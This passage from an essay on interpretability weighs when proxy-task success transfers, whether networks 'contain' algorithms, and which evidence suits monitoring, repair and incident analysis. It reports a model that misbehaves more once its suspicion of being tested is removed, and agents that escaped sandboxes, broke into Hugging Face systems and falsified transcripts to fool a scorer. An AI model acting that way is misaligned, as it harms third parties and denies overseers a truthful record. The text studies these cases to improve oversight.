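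### When does success on a proxy task transfer?

Joshi and colleagues accept usefulness as a reasonable goal, but argue that success on a proxy task must come with reasons to expect success elsewhere. If two explanations of the success fit the evidence equally well, but only one implies that the method will work in new conditions, the success alone does not show whether it will.

The Sonnet 4.5 result is a useful test of this argument. The vector may have raised misbehaviour from 0% to 8% by removing the model's suspicion that it was being tested, revealing how it behaves otherwise. It may also have weakened something else, such as the model's general caution. Both explanations account for the rise, but only the first makes 8% a reasonable estimate of misbehaviour outside tests. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could compare the effect with that of other vectors of the same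 size, or check whether steering changes behaviour in situations the model already believes are real. The existing evidence may be enough for the narrower conclusion that the original 0% was not reassuring.

The argument is too strong if it requires researchers to exclude every rival explanation before relying on a method, because they can also test transfer directly. For example, hierarchical heads still predicted the nesting rule, though less well, for combinations of depth and weight decay that were not used to choose the predictor. Such a test supports predictions for similar cases, but the less similar a new case is, the more the prediction depends on an explanation.

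### Do networks really contain algorithms?

This dispute stems from an older one in the philosophy of science. Realists hold that the concepts in a successful theory, such as quarks, refer to things that exist. Instrumentalists hold that the purpose of a theory is to predict what we can observe, and that its concepts can serve this purpose without referring to anything. Li and colleagues call their aim instrumentalist. They treat "this model uses hierarchical structure" as part of a theory of the model's behaviour, and they are satisfied if they can predict the model's answers from traces of that structure.

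An instrumentalist still has to decide which observations to predict. A correlation may be enough to predict a model's answers, but predicting what happens when someone edits the model requires knowing the effects of edits. For most practical purposes, the choice of what to predict matters more than whether the algorithm is "really" there.

Morrison's proposal to define a network's algorithm by its learning speed fits this way of thinking. It turns a claim about the algorithm into a prediction about further training. The prediction is useful in its own right because developers often retrain models and want to know which changes will be easy.

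However, learning speed depends on more than the algorithm. A network that computes wx + b, with w = 2 and b = 2, can learn 4x + 2 by changing only w, but must change both numbers to learn 4x + 4. Gradient descent changes both at once. If the inputs have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the loss is half the squared error, and the learning rate is 0.1, each step removes a tenth of the remaining error in both w and b. Reducing the typical output error to 0.1 then takes 29 steps for 4x + 2 and 32 for 4x + 4. An optimiser that changed only one number at a time, and took equally long over each, would take twice as long to learn 4x + 4 as 4x + 2.

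Even this small gap arises only because 4x + 4 is further from the original function. A single network's learning times therefore reveal little. Morrison's comparison was more informative because two networks that computed the same function learned different targets more easily, which distance alone can't explain. For a large model, researchers would need to find pairs of new tasks that distinguish between the candidate algorithms, and nobody has shown how to do this for something like refusal.

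### Matching the evidence to the use

A correlation that holds up on fresh examples is enough to predict a model's behavior when the new cases resemble those already tested. Rare failures require far more testing. After n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a million trials takes about three million trials without a failure. If nobody has seen the failure, there are also no examples from which to learn a correlate of it. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes how the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, hopes to estimate such rates from the structure of the algorithm the model has learned. This would need an account of the mechanism that is accurate enough to support calculations, and the full method is still an aspiration.

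A monitor has to raise the alarm at the right times, and it can do so by reading an activation that has no effect on the model's behaviour. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) uses sparse autoencoders to trace how unusual inputs, including subtle typos and jailbreak prompts, change a language model's internal activity. A developer can use such a change as a warning without knowing what causes it. However, the correlation between the warning sign and the problem may stop holding without anyone noticing. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that monitors based on causally relevant variables are less likely to fail in this way, but both kinds need regular tests on newly labelled cases.

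Repairing a model requires evidence from interventions. Someone who wanted to strengthen the nesting rule by amplifying the heads that predict it could easily have chosen sign-matching heads and made the model worse. The evidence should also come from the inputs on which the repair has to work, because the effects on familiar strings revealed little about the effects on new ones. It needn't identify a unique mechanism, since a repair that works across a wide range of inputs without unacceptable side effects is a success even if other repairs would have worked too. But developers who want to remove a dangerous ability also have to look for backup components that could restore it.

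**Assigning a cause after an incident** is the most demanding use because it concerns what would have happened in one particular case. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), the outside investigators, from the evaluation group METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had the agents' message board and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. The agents had looked into how to falsify their own transcripts because they believed that a scorer would read them. METR found successful, small-scale falsification in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and could not rule out that it had missed better attempts.

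Transcripts can establish much of what the agents did. To find out whether their belief about the scorer contributed to the break-in, investigators would need to rerun the agents from an earlier saved point, many times with the original instructions and many times with instructions that remove the belief. If the break-in happened in 40 of 50 runs with the original instructions and 10 of 50 with the altered ones, the belief probably made a large difference. This experiment changes only the prompt, so it doesn't require access to activations. Investigators would need that access to find out whether an agent had privately recognised that it was attacking a real company, and they would need experiments on training to find out why training had produced an agent willing to do it.

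The investigators could not run any of these experiments. According to Henry, METR could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either. A company that wants to establish the cause of a future incident has to preserve the model's weights, the full prompts and enough of the surrounding software to rerun the episode.
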